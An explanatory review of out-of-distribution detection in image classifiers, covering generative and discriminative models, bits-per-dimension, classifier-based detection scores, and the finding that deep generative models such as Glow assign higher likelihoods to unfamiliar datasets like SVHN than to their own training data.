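# Generative and discriminative models for detecting unfamiliar inputs, and the representation problem in deep generative models

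## What do generative and discriminative models learn, and what is an unfamiliar input?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising when an input to a machine-learning system comes from a different distribution from the training data. Classifiers need it because they give an answer for every input. A network trained to sort photographs into ten kinds of animal and vehicle will also sort a photograph of a house number into one of the ten, sometimes with high confidence. An old remedy is to train a model of the inputs themselves and withhold the classifier's answer when that model gives the input a low probability. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trace this idea to a 1994 paper by Christopher Bishop. However, their own experiments revealed the likelihood paradox, in which a generative model gives unfamiliar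 images higher likelihoods than its own training data.

### The two kinds of model

Suppose someone collects 100 photographs of cats and dogs and notes the shape of the ears in each. The ear shape is the input x and the animal is the label y.

| | Pointed ears | Floppy ears | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Dog | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

The joint distribution p(x, y) gives the chance of each combination of ear shape x and animal y. For example, the chance of a cat with pointed ears is 0.45. Adding up a column gives p(x), the chance of an ear shape whatever the animal, which is 0.55 for pointed ears. Dividing the joint probability by p(x) gives p(y|x), the chance of a label given the input. The chance that an animal with pointed ears is a cat is therefore 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82.

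A discriminative model learns only p(y|x), which is enough to choose a label but carries no information about how usual the input is. A generative model learns either p(x), which can measure how usual an input is but cannot label it, or p(x, y), from which both p(x) and p(y|x) can be derived. We can't derive p(x) from p(y|x). For example, multiplying both counts in the pointed-ears column by ten makes pointed ears far more common but leaves p(y|x) unchanged.

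Every animal in the collection has ears, so for a photograph of a goldfish p(x) is zero and p(y|x) is zero divided by zero. A table of counts has no entry for this case, but a neural network still gives probabilities for cat and dog, because its outputs sum to one whatever the input. Nalisnick and colleagues stress that high accuracy on the training distribution doesn't guarantee good performance on other inputs, and they cite a case in which rotating a handwritten digit led a network to predict a different digit with high confidence.

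Modelling the inputs is harder than predicting a label from them. Ear shape takes only two values, but a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers, a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel. Each number runs from 0 to 255, so there are 256 to the power 3,072 possible images. Any training set covers only a tiny fraction of them, and the network has to estimate the density everywhere else. In *Machine Learning*, a review for physicists, Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025) note that discriminative models generally do better when data is plentiful, while generative ones can help when it is scarce. A generative classifier, which learns p(x|y) for each class and picks the label by Bayes' rule, falls between the two.

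### What counts as unfamiliar

*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, gives a mathematical definition of "out-of-distribution" (OOD), which it says earlier work lacked. A distribution is OOD relative to a reference distribution if, for any share δ below 1, some region holds more than δ of the new distribution's probability and none of the reference distribution's. Taken strictly, this definition excludes even two normal distributions a hundred standard deviations apart, because each gives every interval some probability. In practice, an image in the benchmarks is OOD if its class is not on the classifier's list.

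Researchers distinguish semantic shift, where new categories appear, from covariate shift, where the categories stay the same but something else about the images changes. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) gives the examples of a system encountering its first bicycle and a system encountering familiar objects at night. The usual convention defines OOD by class, so only the bicycle qualifies. Zhang and colleagues likewise say that a blurry dog should still count as a dog. Yet *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) defines covariate shift as a change in p(x) that leaves p(y|x) unchanged, so an accurate model of the inputs may well react to the blur, and the benchmark will count that reaction as an error.

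Near-OOD and far-OOD describe how different the unfamiliar inputs are. *OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of the benchmark, used near-OOD for data with only a semantic shift and far-OOD for data with an obvious covariate shift as well, and *COOkeD* (2025) still uses this distinction. For a classifier of small object photographs, other objects are near-OOD and handwritten digits are far-OOD. Sorting by meaning no longer works with the thousand varied classes of ImageNet, so Zhang and colleagues sort those test sets by how badly existing detectors do on them, which makes "near-OOD" mostly a label for the harder test sets.

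Test sets of supposedly unfamiliar images can also contain familiar objects. In *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) inspected 400 random images from each of the common out-of-distribution (OOD) test sets for ImageNet. They found that 59.5% of the unambiguous images in Places contained an object from a familiar class. The benchmark counts it as an error when a detector correctly accepts such an image.

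Detecting an unfamiliar input and classifying a familiar one are separate tasks. A system trained on cats and dogs could classify both perfectly and still label a goldfish as a cat. It could also reject every goldfish but confuse cats with dogs.

A handful of image sets recur in the experiments:

- CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as airplane, bird and truck.
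- CIFAR-100 has the same number and size of photographs, in 100 classes.
- SVHN has colour pictures of house numbers, also 32 by 32.
- MNIST has handwritten digits in grey, 28 by 28.
- FashionMNIST has grey pictures of clothing and shoes in the same format as MNIST.
- CelebA has photographs of celebrities' faces.
- ImageNet, in its usual version, has about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes; work on likelihoods often shrinks them to 32 by 32 or 64 by 64.

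### Likelihood and its units

Most generative models learn by maximum likelihood, or by something close to it: training adjusts the parameters to make the average of log p(x) over the training data as high as possible. Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, explain the choice through the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the model's distribution lies from the true one:

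KL(p_data ‖ p_model) = average over the data of [log p_data(x) − log p_model(x)]

The term log p_data(x) does not depend on the model, so minimising the divergence is equivalent to maximising the average log-likelihood. The divergence is infinite if the model gives zero density to a region where real data occur, so training pushes the model to cover all of the data. Placing density where no data occur raises the divergence only indirectly, because the total must come to one and less density is left for the real data. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, illustrate this by fitting a single bell-shaped distribution to data in several clusters. The distribution fitted by maximum likelihood covers all the clusters and a good deal of empty space between them.

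For most of these models, p(x) is a density, not a probability. A quantity spread evenly between 0 and 0.1 has density 10 in that range, whereas a probability can't exceed 1. Integrating the density over a region gives a probability. Pixel values are whole numbers, so a continuous model can raise its likelihood without limit by putting ever narrower spikes on those numbers. The standard fix is to add uniform random noise between 0 and 1 to every pixel value. Theis and colleagues prove that the average log-density on the noisy data then can't exceed the average log-probability that a matching discrete model gives the original images, so the spikes no longer help. This fix suits diffusion models less well because they train on images with Gaussian noise. *Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start* (2025) points out that testing them with uniform noise worsens their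 likelihoods.

Papers usually report the result in bits per dimension (BPD), the negative log-likelihood in base 2 divided by the number D of values in the input:

BPD(x) = −log₂ p(x) / D

A lower figure means that the data are more likely under the model. The figure is also the number of bits that a compression scheme based on the model would need for each colour value. For CIFAR-10, *Pixel Recurrent Neural Networks* (van den Oord, Kalchbrenner and Kavukcuoglu, 2016) lists 8.00 for a uniform guess, 4.70 for a multivariate Gaussian and 3.00 for the paper's best network.

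Small differences in BPD correspond to enormous likelihood ratios. One bit per dimension over 3,072 values is 3,072 bits, so an image that scores 2 BPD is 2 to the power 3,072 times as likely as one that scores 3, a factor with 925 digits. Even a gap of 0.01 BPD is a factor of about 1.8 billion. Dividing by D can also make a large difference in sample quality hard to see. Theis and colleagues imagine a mixture that draws from an excellent model 1% of the time and produces white noise the other 99%. Its log-likelihood on any image is lower than the excellent model's by at most log 100, or about 6.6 bits. That is roughly 0.002 BPD on a CIFAR-10 image, so the two models' published averages would be almost the same even though nearly everything the mixture generates is noise.

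### Five families of generative model

To turn a network's output into a probability density, we have to divide it by its total over all possible images, which nobody can compute for an expressive network. Lai and colleagues present the main families of generative models as different ways around this problem.

Autoregressive models treat an image as a sequence of values and predict each value from the ones before it, so that p(x) = p(x₁) p(x₂|x₁) ⋯ p(x_D|x₁, …, x_{D−1}). The networks of van den Oord and colleagues go through the image row by row and, for every colour value, output a probability for each of the 256 possibilities. Training maximises the log-probability of the observed values. Each factor sums to one by construction, so their product is the exact likelihood. Generating an image is slow because the network must produce the values one at a time.

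Normalizing flows use an invertible function f that turns an image x into a vector z of the same size, for which the designer has chosen a simple distribution p_Z, typically a standard Gaussian. The change-of-variables formula then gives the exact likelihood:

log p(x) = log p_Z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f(x)/∂x|

The determinant measures how much f stretches or shrinks volume around x. If f doubles a single number, points are twice as far apart in z as in x, and the density at x is twice the density at z. Training maximises the sum of the two terms. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) lists invertibility and a tractable determinant as the constraints on a flow's architecture, and contrasts them with the fixed order that autoregressive models require. A common design leaves half of the values unchanged and uses them to compute a scale and a shift for the other half, so the determinant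 is the product of the scales.

A variational autoencoder (VAE) assumes that each image arises from a hidden vector z, usually much smaller than the image. A decoder network gives p(x|z). The likelihood is the integral of p(x|z)p(z) over every z, which is out of reach, so a second network, the encoder, supplies a guess q(z|x) at which hidden vectors could have produced the image. Both networks train together to raise the evidence lower bound (ELBO):

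log p(x) ≥ E_{q(z|x)}[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second keeps the hidden vectors close to their simple prior distribution. The gap between the bound and the true log-likelihood is KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x)), the error in the encoder's approximation of p(z|x). This gap can vary between images, so the image with the higher bound may have the lower likelihood.

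Diffusion models start from a fixed process that adds Gaussian noise to a training image until only noise is left. A network learns to reverse this process by estimating the noise in a corrupted image, usually with a squared-error loss. With suitable weights, the losses over all noise levels add up to a lower bound on the log-likelihood, which is why Lai and colleagues class these models with VAEs. Duarte and colleagues say that the models allow exact likelihoods, which is also fair, because the trained network defines a differential equation that turns noise into images without randomness, much as a flow does, and solving it gives log p(x). In practice, the calculation relies on a numerical solver and often on a random estimate of how volume changes. *StAD* (2026) replaces that random estimate with a small trained network and needs about a quarter as many evaluations. Its average on CIFAR-10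 agrees with the older method to about 0.02 BPD, with some scatter between images. That difference is small for a published average, but it amounts to about 61 bits per image, and a detector has to judge images one at a time.

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of a generator, which turns random noise into images, and a discriminator, which learns to distinguish those images from real ones. The generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. Neither network computes p(x), so Nalisnick and colleagues left GANs out of their tests.

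| Family | What training optimises | Likelihood of a given image |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | Log-likelihood | Exact |
| Normalizing flow | Log-likelihood | Exact |
| VAE | ELBO | Lower bound |
| Diffusion | Denoising error | Lower bound, or a numerical value from the differential equation |
| GAN | Contest with a discriminator | None |

### Scoring a detector

A detector gives each input a score for how unfamiliar it seems and rejects the input if the score passes a threshold. With a generative model, the obvious score is the negative log-likelihood. Take a detector that gives whole-number scores to 20 in-distribution (ID) inputs and 10 OOD inputs:

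| Unfamiliarity score | ID inputs | OOD inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 |
| 6 | 0 | 4 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random OOD input scores higher than a random ID input, with a tie counting as half. Of the 200 such pairs here, the OOD input scores higher in 174 and ties in 15, so the AUROC is (174 + 7.5)/200, or about 0.91. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. An AUROC below 0.5 means that the detector tends to score familiar inputs higher than unfamiliar ones.

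FPR95 instead uses a single threshold, the one that accepts 95% of ID inputs. Here, accepting every score up to 4 lets through 19 of the 20 ID inputs and 4 of the 10 OOD inputs, so FPR95 is 40%. The same detector has an AUROC of 0.91, but it misses four in ten unfamiliar inputs at a threshold someone might really use.

Papers differ on which group they call "positive". *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) treats ID inputs as positive, which gives the FPR95 above. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD inputs as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of familiar inputs that the detector wrongly rejects when it catches 95% of the unfamiliar ones. The choice changes FPR95 but not AUROC. In the table, catching at least 95% of the ten OOD inputs means catching all ten, which requires a threshold low enough to reject 12 of the 20 familiar inputs, so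 FPR95 is 60% under the second definition.

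## How do classifiers flag unfamiliar inputs, and why should modelling the inputs do better?

The cheapest unfamiliarity score comes from the classifier itself, since labelling an image already produces most of the numbers the score needs. The encoder turns the image x into a feature vector h, often with 512 or 2,048 entries. A final linear layer turns h into one number per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits f₁, …, f_K into probabilities:

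p(y = k|x) = exp(f_k) / [exp(f₁) + ⋯ + exp(f_K)]

A detector can take its score from the probabilities, the logits, the features or a mixture of them.

### Scores from the probabilities and logits

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, scored each input by the largest probability the classifier gave to any class, called the maximum softmax probability (MSP). The detector rejects an input when its MSP falls below a threshold. The MSP can be a very poor measure of confidence. A classifier of handwritten digits, given random noise, assigned its chosen digit an average probability of 91%. But detection depends only on the order of the scores, and real digits usually scored even higher, so the AUROC for detecting that noise was 0.90.

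The MSP ignores the overall level of the logits. Logits of 8, 2 and 1 give an MSP of 0.997, and so do logits of 2, −4 and −5, because subtracting 6 from all three leaves the probabilities unchanged. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, keep the level by using the energy:

E(x) = −log [exp(f₁) + ⋯ + exp(f_K)]

The detector rejects inputs with high energy. When one logit dominates, the energy is close to minus that logit, so here it is about −8 for the first input and −2 for the second. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the same classifier gave a CIFAR-10 photograph and an SVHN house number MSPs of 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11, which are much easier to tell apart.

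They also say the energy is aligned with the density of the inputs, because training tends to lower the energy of the training data. But the training loss depends only on p(y|x), and adding the same function of x to every logit changes the energy without changing p(y|x). So the energy may happen to follow −log p(x), but the loss does not require it to.

### Scores from the features

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, fit a simple density model to the features. They average the training features of each class c to get a mean μ_c, and pool the scatter around these means into a single covariance matrix Σ. The score of a new input is its squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

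M(x) = min over c of (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

The inverse covariance scales each displacement relative to the usual spread in that direction. A displacement of 1 along an axis where the features have a standard deviation of 0.1 adds 100 to the score, but it adds only 0.01 where the standard deviation is 10. If each class is Gaussian with covariance Σ, then −M(x)/2 is the log-density of the features under the nearest class, up to a constant.

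Lee and colleagues defend the Gaussian assumption by noting that Gaussian classes with a shared covariance lead to exactly the softmax form of p(y|x). But other distributions lead to the same form, so the softmax form doesn't imply Gaussian classes. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) tested their classifier's features for normality and rejected it for every class.

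Sun and colleagues avoid the assumption by storing the features of the training images. They rescale every feature vector to length 1, measure the distance from the new input to each stored vector, and use the distance to the k-th nearest as the score, with k = 50 for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for ImageNet. A large distance means few training images lie nearby, so this too is a rough density estimate. Rescaling matters because familiar images tend to have longer feature vectors, which can put them far from one another. Without it, FPR95 on the ImageNet task was 61 percentage points worse.

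The last layer also throws information away. A linear layer that turns 2,048 features into 1,000 logits ignores at least 1,048 directions in feature space, so an input can be very odd in those directions without any effect on its logits. The method of Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, short for virtual-logit matching, combines features and logits in three steps:

1. Find the directions in which the training features vary most. The part of h that lies outside them is the residual.
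2. Multiply the length of the residual by a constant α to get a "virtual logit" for an imaginary extra class. The constant is the average largest logit on the training data divided by the average residual length, which puts the virtual logit on the same scale as the real ones.
3. Apply the softmax to all K + 1 logits. The probability of the extra class is the unfamiliarity score.

Suppose α is 3 and two inputs both have real logits of 8, 2 and 1. A residual of length 2 gives a virtual logit of 6 and a score of 0.12, while a residual of length 5 gives a virtual logit of 15 and a score above 0.99. The MSP and the energy are the same for both inputs. Wang and colleagues show that ranking inputs by this score is the same as ranking them by the virtual logit plus the energy.

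The two kinds of model are therefore less distinct in practice than by definition. In *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025) regard the Mahalanobis, energy and nearest-neighbour scores as stand-ins for density estimates in feature space. But the features still come from a network trained only to predict labels.

### Training on sample outliers

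Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, change the training instead of the score. They add a second set of images that belong to none of the classes, and train the network to spread its probability evenly over the classes when it receives one of them. For a detector based on the MSP, the loss is

average over ID images of [−log p(y|x)] + λ × average over outliers of [−(1/K) Σ_k log p(k|x)]

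with λ = 0.5 in their image experiments. The CIFAR classifiers saw pictures from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection gathered from the web, after the researchers had removed those that also appear in CIFAR. The test outliers came from other datasets.

A short calculation shows what the extra term does. Let q(x) be the density of the sample outliers. Minimising the loss separately at each x gives the best possible output for class k:

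[p(x) p(k|x) + λ q(x)/K] / [p(x) + λ q(x)]

Suppose there are ten classes, λ = 0.5, and an input x for which p(k|x) is 1 for one class. If the outliers are ten times as dense at x as the training data, the best output for that class is 25%. If they are a hundredth as dense, it is above 99%. The MSP now depends on the ratio of p(x) to q(x), which ordinary training doesn't require the network to learn.

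The method is useful only if it carries over to outliers unlike those used in training, and Hendrycks and colleagues found that it often does. On CIFAR-10, with the threshold set to catch 95% of outliers, the share of familiar images wrongly rejected fell from 34.9% to 9.5%. A house-number classifier trained with natural photographs as outliers could also detect emojis. But images distorted with noise made poor training outliers, because the network memorised the noise pattern and got no better at detecting anything else. *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (2022) reports that the method works poorly when the normal data are very diverse or the anomalies very subtle. For example, training on random natural photographs did little to help a network detect defects in manufactured parts.

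### The objection to relying on p(y|x)

In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) object that a learned p(y|x) must extrapolate on the inputs a detector is supposed to catch. The usual loss is an average over the training data, so it doesn't directly constrain the output anywhere else. Where p(x) is zero, as for the goldfish among the cats and dogs, there is no true p(y|x) to learn.

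Knowing p(y|x) perfectly wouldn't remove the problem. Suppose that each input is a single number and that two equally common classes have the normal distributions N(−1, 1) and N(1, 1). Bayes' rule gives

p(second class|x) = 1 / [1 + exp(−2x)]

and the density of the inputs, relative to its value at 0, is

p(x)/p(0) = exp(−x²/2) × [exp(x) + exp(−x)]/2

The table gives the values at three points, with −x and x as the logits for the energy and x itself as the feature for the Mahalanobis distance.

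| | x = 0 | x = 1 | x = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.50 | 0.88 | 1 − 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Energy | −0.7 | −1.1 | −10.0 |
| Squared Mahalanobis distance | 1 | 0 | 81 |
| p(x)/p(0) | 1 | 0.94 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ |

At x = 10 the classifier gives the second class a probability of almost 1, so by the MSP this is the most familiar of the three inputs. Yet the density there is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ of its value at 0. The classifier's probability would be justified if every input came from one of the two classes. But suppose that 1% of inputs come from another source, spread evenly between −50 and 50. An input at 10 is then about 2 × 10¹⁴ times as likely to come from that source as from the two classes together, so a probability of almost 1 for the second class is far too high.

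The energy also fails, but only because of the choice of logits. Using log p(x, y) as the logits would give the same class probabilities and make the energy equal −log p(x). The labels alone don't determine which logits to use. The Mahalanobis distance succeeds, but here it is computed on the whole input, whereas a trained encoder can discard anything that doesn't help to separate its classes.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) focus on this weakness in their position paper, *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They argue that logit-based scores measure whether the network is unsure which of its labels to assign, while feature-based scores measure whether the input's features lie far from those seen in training. In their view, neither kind of score measures whether the input came from a different distribution, and they see no easy fix.

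In one experiment, a network learned to tell airplanes, cats and trucks apart with 95% accuracy. The task didn't require features that distinguish cats from dogs, and the network's features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats. The Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. Uncertainty about the label can also make familiar inputs look unfamiliar. ImageNet photographs that contain several objects are familiar but have no single right label, and logit-based scores separated them from new classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

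Li and colleagues also estimated how well any feature-based score could perform. They trained a linear "oracle" on the features of both familiar images and the unfamiliar ones, which a real detector doesn't see in advance. Even the oracle couldn't cleanly separate the harder test sets. They call the remaining error irreducible, which is a little too strong because a non-linear detector might separate features that a linear one can't. A second result doesn't depend on that claim. Keeping only the feature directions that best exposed a particular set of outliers raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than ten percentage points on average. But the directions that suited one set made detection worse on others, so the right directions can't be chosen without knowing the outliers.

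The usual remedies run into similar limits:

- Ensembles and Bayesian methods measure disagreement among the networks that fit the training data. With enough data these networks agree, although OOD inputs are no less common than before.
- An extra "anything else" class works for outliers like those in training. A network trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class, recognised bottles and cans as outliers but missed hamsters and mice.
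- Outlier exposure lowered a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy by more than 10% on altered images of familiar classes, which it should still have been able to label.

Classifier-based detection is defended mainly because it often works. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits Hendrycks and Gimpel with showing that models of p(y|x) can detect OOD inputs and that models of p(x) "are not necessarily needed". Li and colleagues themselves describe the MSP as highly competitive, even on the more careful benchmarks. The three-class experiment is an unusually hard case, because a network that must separate a thousand classes needs many features, and some of these will also distinguish classes it has never seen. Li and colleagues accept that pretraining on large and varied data generally helps, although even with the largest network they tested,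 their oracle had an error of over 5% on new classes.

Some apparent failures also come from the benchmarks. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) traces one to a test set whose "unfamiliar" images included a class from the training data. Correcting the mistake raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. The paper still treats its finding as a complement to the argument of Li and colleagues, since a faulty test set doesn't explain why a network that never had to tell dogs from cats represents them similarly. Their argument shows that a classifier's features aren't guaranteed to separate unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones, but not that they usually fail to. Whether a model of the inputs does better is partly an empirical question.

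### Rejecting inputs of low density

Bishop's 1994 proposal to reject inputs of low density follows from Bayes' rule, as Järve and colleagues explain, if we treat novel inputs as one more class, spread uniformly over a region of the input space. Let α be the share of inputs that are novel and c their constant density. An input is more likely to be novel than familiar when αc > (1 − α)p(x), or equivalently when

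p(x) < αc/(1 − α)

In the two-class example, α is 0.01. The other source is spread over a range of 100, so c is 0.01. The threshold is therefore about 10⁻⁴, and the detector rejects inputs below about −4.9 or above about 4.9. It wrongly rejects roughly one familiar input in 20,000 and misses the 10% of novel inputs that fall between those limits. No other rule based on x makes fewer errors overall.

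We rarely know α or c, but Järve and colleagues show that they affect only where the threshold should go. Their argument uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about choosing between two distributions. Write p_OOD(x) for the density of the unfamiliar inputs. Among all detectors with the same rate of false alarms, the lemma says that the one catching the most OOD inputs rejects those with the highest likelihood ratio:

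r(x) = p_OOD(x)/p(x)

Rejecting the inputs in a small region adds false alarms in proportion to p(x) and catches OOD inputs in proportion to p_OOD(x). To catch the most OOD inputs within a fixed limit on false alarms, a detector should start by rejecting the regions with the most detections per false alarm, which are those with the highest r(x).

If OOD inputs are uniformly distributed, p_OOD(x) is a constant c and r(x) = c/p(x). Ranking inputs by decreasing r(x) is then the same as ranking them by increasing p(x). Thresholding p(x) is therefore optimal at every false-alarm rate, so no other score can have a higher AUROC. The detector needs no examples of outliers and no estimate of how common they are.

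This assumes that an outlier is equally likely to appear anywhere in the input space. Sun and colleagues justify their nearest-neighbour score with a similar assumption, that outliers are spread evenly over the parts of feature space where training data are sparse. Uniformity over the input space is unrealistic for raw images, because a picture drawn uniformly from all possible 32-by-32 images looks like coloured static, whereas pictures of house numbers and faces occupy tiny, highly structured parts of that space. Uniformity also depends on the coordinates, since outliers spread evenly over pixel values are generally not spread evenly over a network's features.

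When the assumption fails, the density can be worse than the classifier's own score. If the outliers in the two-class example all lay very close to 0, where the density is highest, a density threshold would reject nearly every familiar input before it rejected an outlier. The MSP would catch them because it is lowest there. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath prove that no score, even one that uses the true p(x), can beat guessing against every possible OOD distribution, so some assumption about the outliers is unavoidable.

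The OOD inputs don't need to be uniformly distributed if they all lie where p(x) is zero, because the true density then separates them perfectly from familiar inputs. CIFAR-10 consists of images of animals and vehicles, so sampling from its distribution would never produce one of SVHN's close-ups of house numbers. A good enough model of CIFAR-10 should therefore give SVHN images a density near zero.

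## What happened when deep generative models were tested?

Nalisnick and colleagues tested this prediction with Glow, a normalizing flow that Kingma and Dhariwal introduced in 2018. They trained one Glow model on CIFAR-10 and another on FashionMNIST. They then used each model to score test images from its own dataset and from an unfamiliar one in the same format, SVHN for the CIFAR-10 model and MNIST for the FashionMNIST model. If low density marks unfamiliar inputs, the unfamiliar dataset should have the higher BPD.

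| Training data | Images scored | Average BPD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, training images | 3.386 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, test images | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN, test images | 2.389 |
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST, training images | 2.902 |
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST, test images | 2.958 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST, test images | 1.833 |

In both cases the unfamiliar images had the lower BPD, and so the higher likelihood. The CIFAR-10 model's gap was 1.075 BPD, or about 3,300 bits per image of 3,072 values. A compression scheme based on that model would need about 1,330 bytes for an average CIFAR-10 photograph and 917 for an average house-number image. The gap between FashionMNIST and MNIST, whose images have 784 values, was about 880 bits per image.

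A few extreme images could distort an average, so Nalisnick and colleagues also plotted the likelihoods of individual images. The whole SVHN distribution was shifted towards higher values. Overfitting doesn't explain the result, because the CIFAR-10 model's scores on its training and test images differ by only 0.078 BPD, less than a tenth of the gap to SVHN. The model was smaller than the original Glow, so that it would fit on one graphics processor, but it performed almost as well, with 3.46 BPD on CIFAR-10 compared with the original's 3.35.

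### Ruling out simple causes

The reversal seen in Glow also appeared in Real NVP, an earlier flow, and on both pairs of datasets in a VAE and in PixelCNN, an autoregressive model. These models compute or approximate the likelihood in different ways, so an error in one method can't explain all the results.

Other datasets gave similar results. A Glow model trained on CelebA gave higher likelihoods to SVHN images than to photographs of faces. One trained on ImageNet gave higher likelihoods to SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 than to ImageNet, although the difference was large only for SVHN.

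Nalisnick and colleagues then looked for a cause inside the flow. For the CIFAR-10 model, SVHN images had slightly lower densities in z, as hoped, but their log-determinants, or volume terms, were so much higher that their total log-likelihood was higher too. To test whether the volume term was the cause, the researchers trained a version of Glow whose coupling layers shift values without scaling them, which makes the volume term the same for every image. SVHN still had the higher likelihood. They attribute this result to SVHN pixels having roughly the same average values as CIFAR-10 pixels but varying less around them.

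Two other possible remedies failed:

- Stopping the training early would not have helped, because SVHN had the lower BPD throughout training.
- Averaging the likelihoods of five Glow models, each trained from a different random starting point, left the gap almost unchanged, so the five models shared the error.

Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019), in *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models*, examined another possible cause, the standard Gaussian that flows and VAEs usually use for z. A Gaussian has one peak, whereas pictures of clothing fall into clusters such as trousers and sneakers. A smooth mapping between the two may leave high density in the gaps between clusters. Kamoi and Kobayashi trained models on only those two FashionMNIST classes and replaced the single Gaussian with a mixture of two, one for each class. With Glow, this nearly doubled the average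 negative log-likelihood of MNIST digits, from 1,372 to 2,680, so the choice of distribution matters. But the reversal also occurred when they trained a model with one Gaussian on a single class, so a mismatch between one peak and several classes can't be the whole cause.

Other researchers reported similar failures at about the same time. Hyunsun Choi and Eric Jang independently found the reversal with Glow on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, who proposed outlier exposure, found that PixelCNN++, a refined version of PixelCNN, also detected outliers unreliably.

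### Why reversing the score doesn't help

Rejecting the images with the highest likelihoods isn't a reliable fix, because whether unfamiliar images get higher or lower likelihoods depends on which dataset the model learns from. Nalisnick and colleagues found that a Glow model trained on SVHN gives CIFAR-10 images lower likelihoods than SVHN images, as expected, and that a model trained on MNIST gives FashionMNIST images lower likelihoods than MNIST images. Rejecting the highest likelihoods would fail on these pairs, and someone who doesn't know what the outliers will look like can't tell whether to reject high or low likelihoods.

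Artificial images show the same problem within a single model. The Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 gave these averages:

| Images | Average BPD |
|---|---|
| Uniform grey, every value 128 | 0.589 |
| SVHN, test images | 2.389 |
| CIFAR-10, test images | 3.464 |
| Random pixel values | 15.773 |

The plain grey image has the highest likelihood, and random static has by far the lowest. A detector that rejects low likelihoods would catch the static but accept the grey image, while one that rejects high likelihoods would do the opposite. Bishop's rule is optimal for outliers like static, but not for house numbers or blank images.

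The CIFAR-10 model had still learned something specific to its training data. As expected, SVHN's images of house numbers are less likely under this model than under one trained on SVHN. They average 2.389 BPD under the first and 2.057 under the second, a difference of about 1,020 bits per image. The failure appears when we compare different images under the same model, which is what a likelihood threshold does.

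### Diffusion models

The reversal has also appeared in diffusion models, even though they fit images well. Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, trained a diffusion model on CIFAR-10 pixels and plotted the negative log-likelihoods of CIFAR-10 and SVHN images. The SVHN values were lower, so the model again assigned higher likelihoods to the house-number images.

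Heng, Thiery and Soh (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model*, had already measured the effect. They used the negative ELBO of a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliarity score and obtained an AUROC of 0.091 against SVHN. This means that when a CIFAR-10 photograph was paired with an SVHN house number, the house number had the higher bound on its likelihood about 91% of the time. They scored the training images of both datasets, which if anything should have favoured CIFAR-10, because the model was trained on those photographs.

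*DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) lists an AUROC of 0.545 for diffusion likelihood on the same pair, which is close to guessing and far from a reversal. This is an older result, since the paper's likelihood figures for all twelve pairs of datasets match those in *EigenScore* (Shoushtari, Wang and colleagues, 2025) to the third decimal. There is therefore only one measurement near 0.5 to explain.

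The tests differ in several ways:

- Heng and colleagues scored training images, while Javid and colleagues describe a protocol with 500 test images from each dataset. With samples of that size, chance would typically move the AUROC by about 0.02, which is far too little to explain the difference.
- The diffusion models are different. Javid and colleagues use denoisers trained with a newer recipe called EDM.
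- The scores may differ as well. Heng and colleagues use the negative ELBO, but "negative log-likelihood" can also refer to a value from the differential equation or to a cruder approximation, and these need not rank images in the same order.

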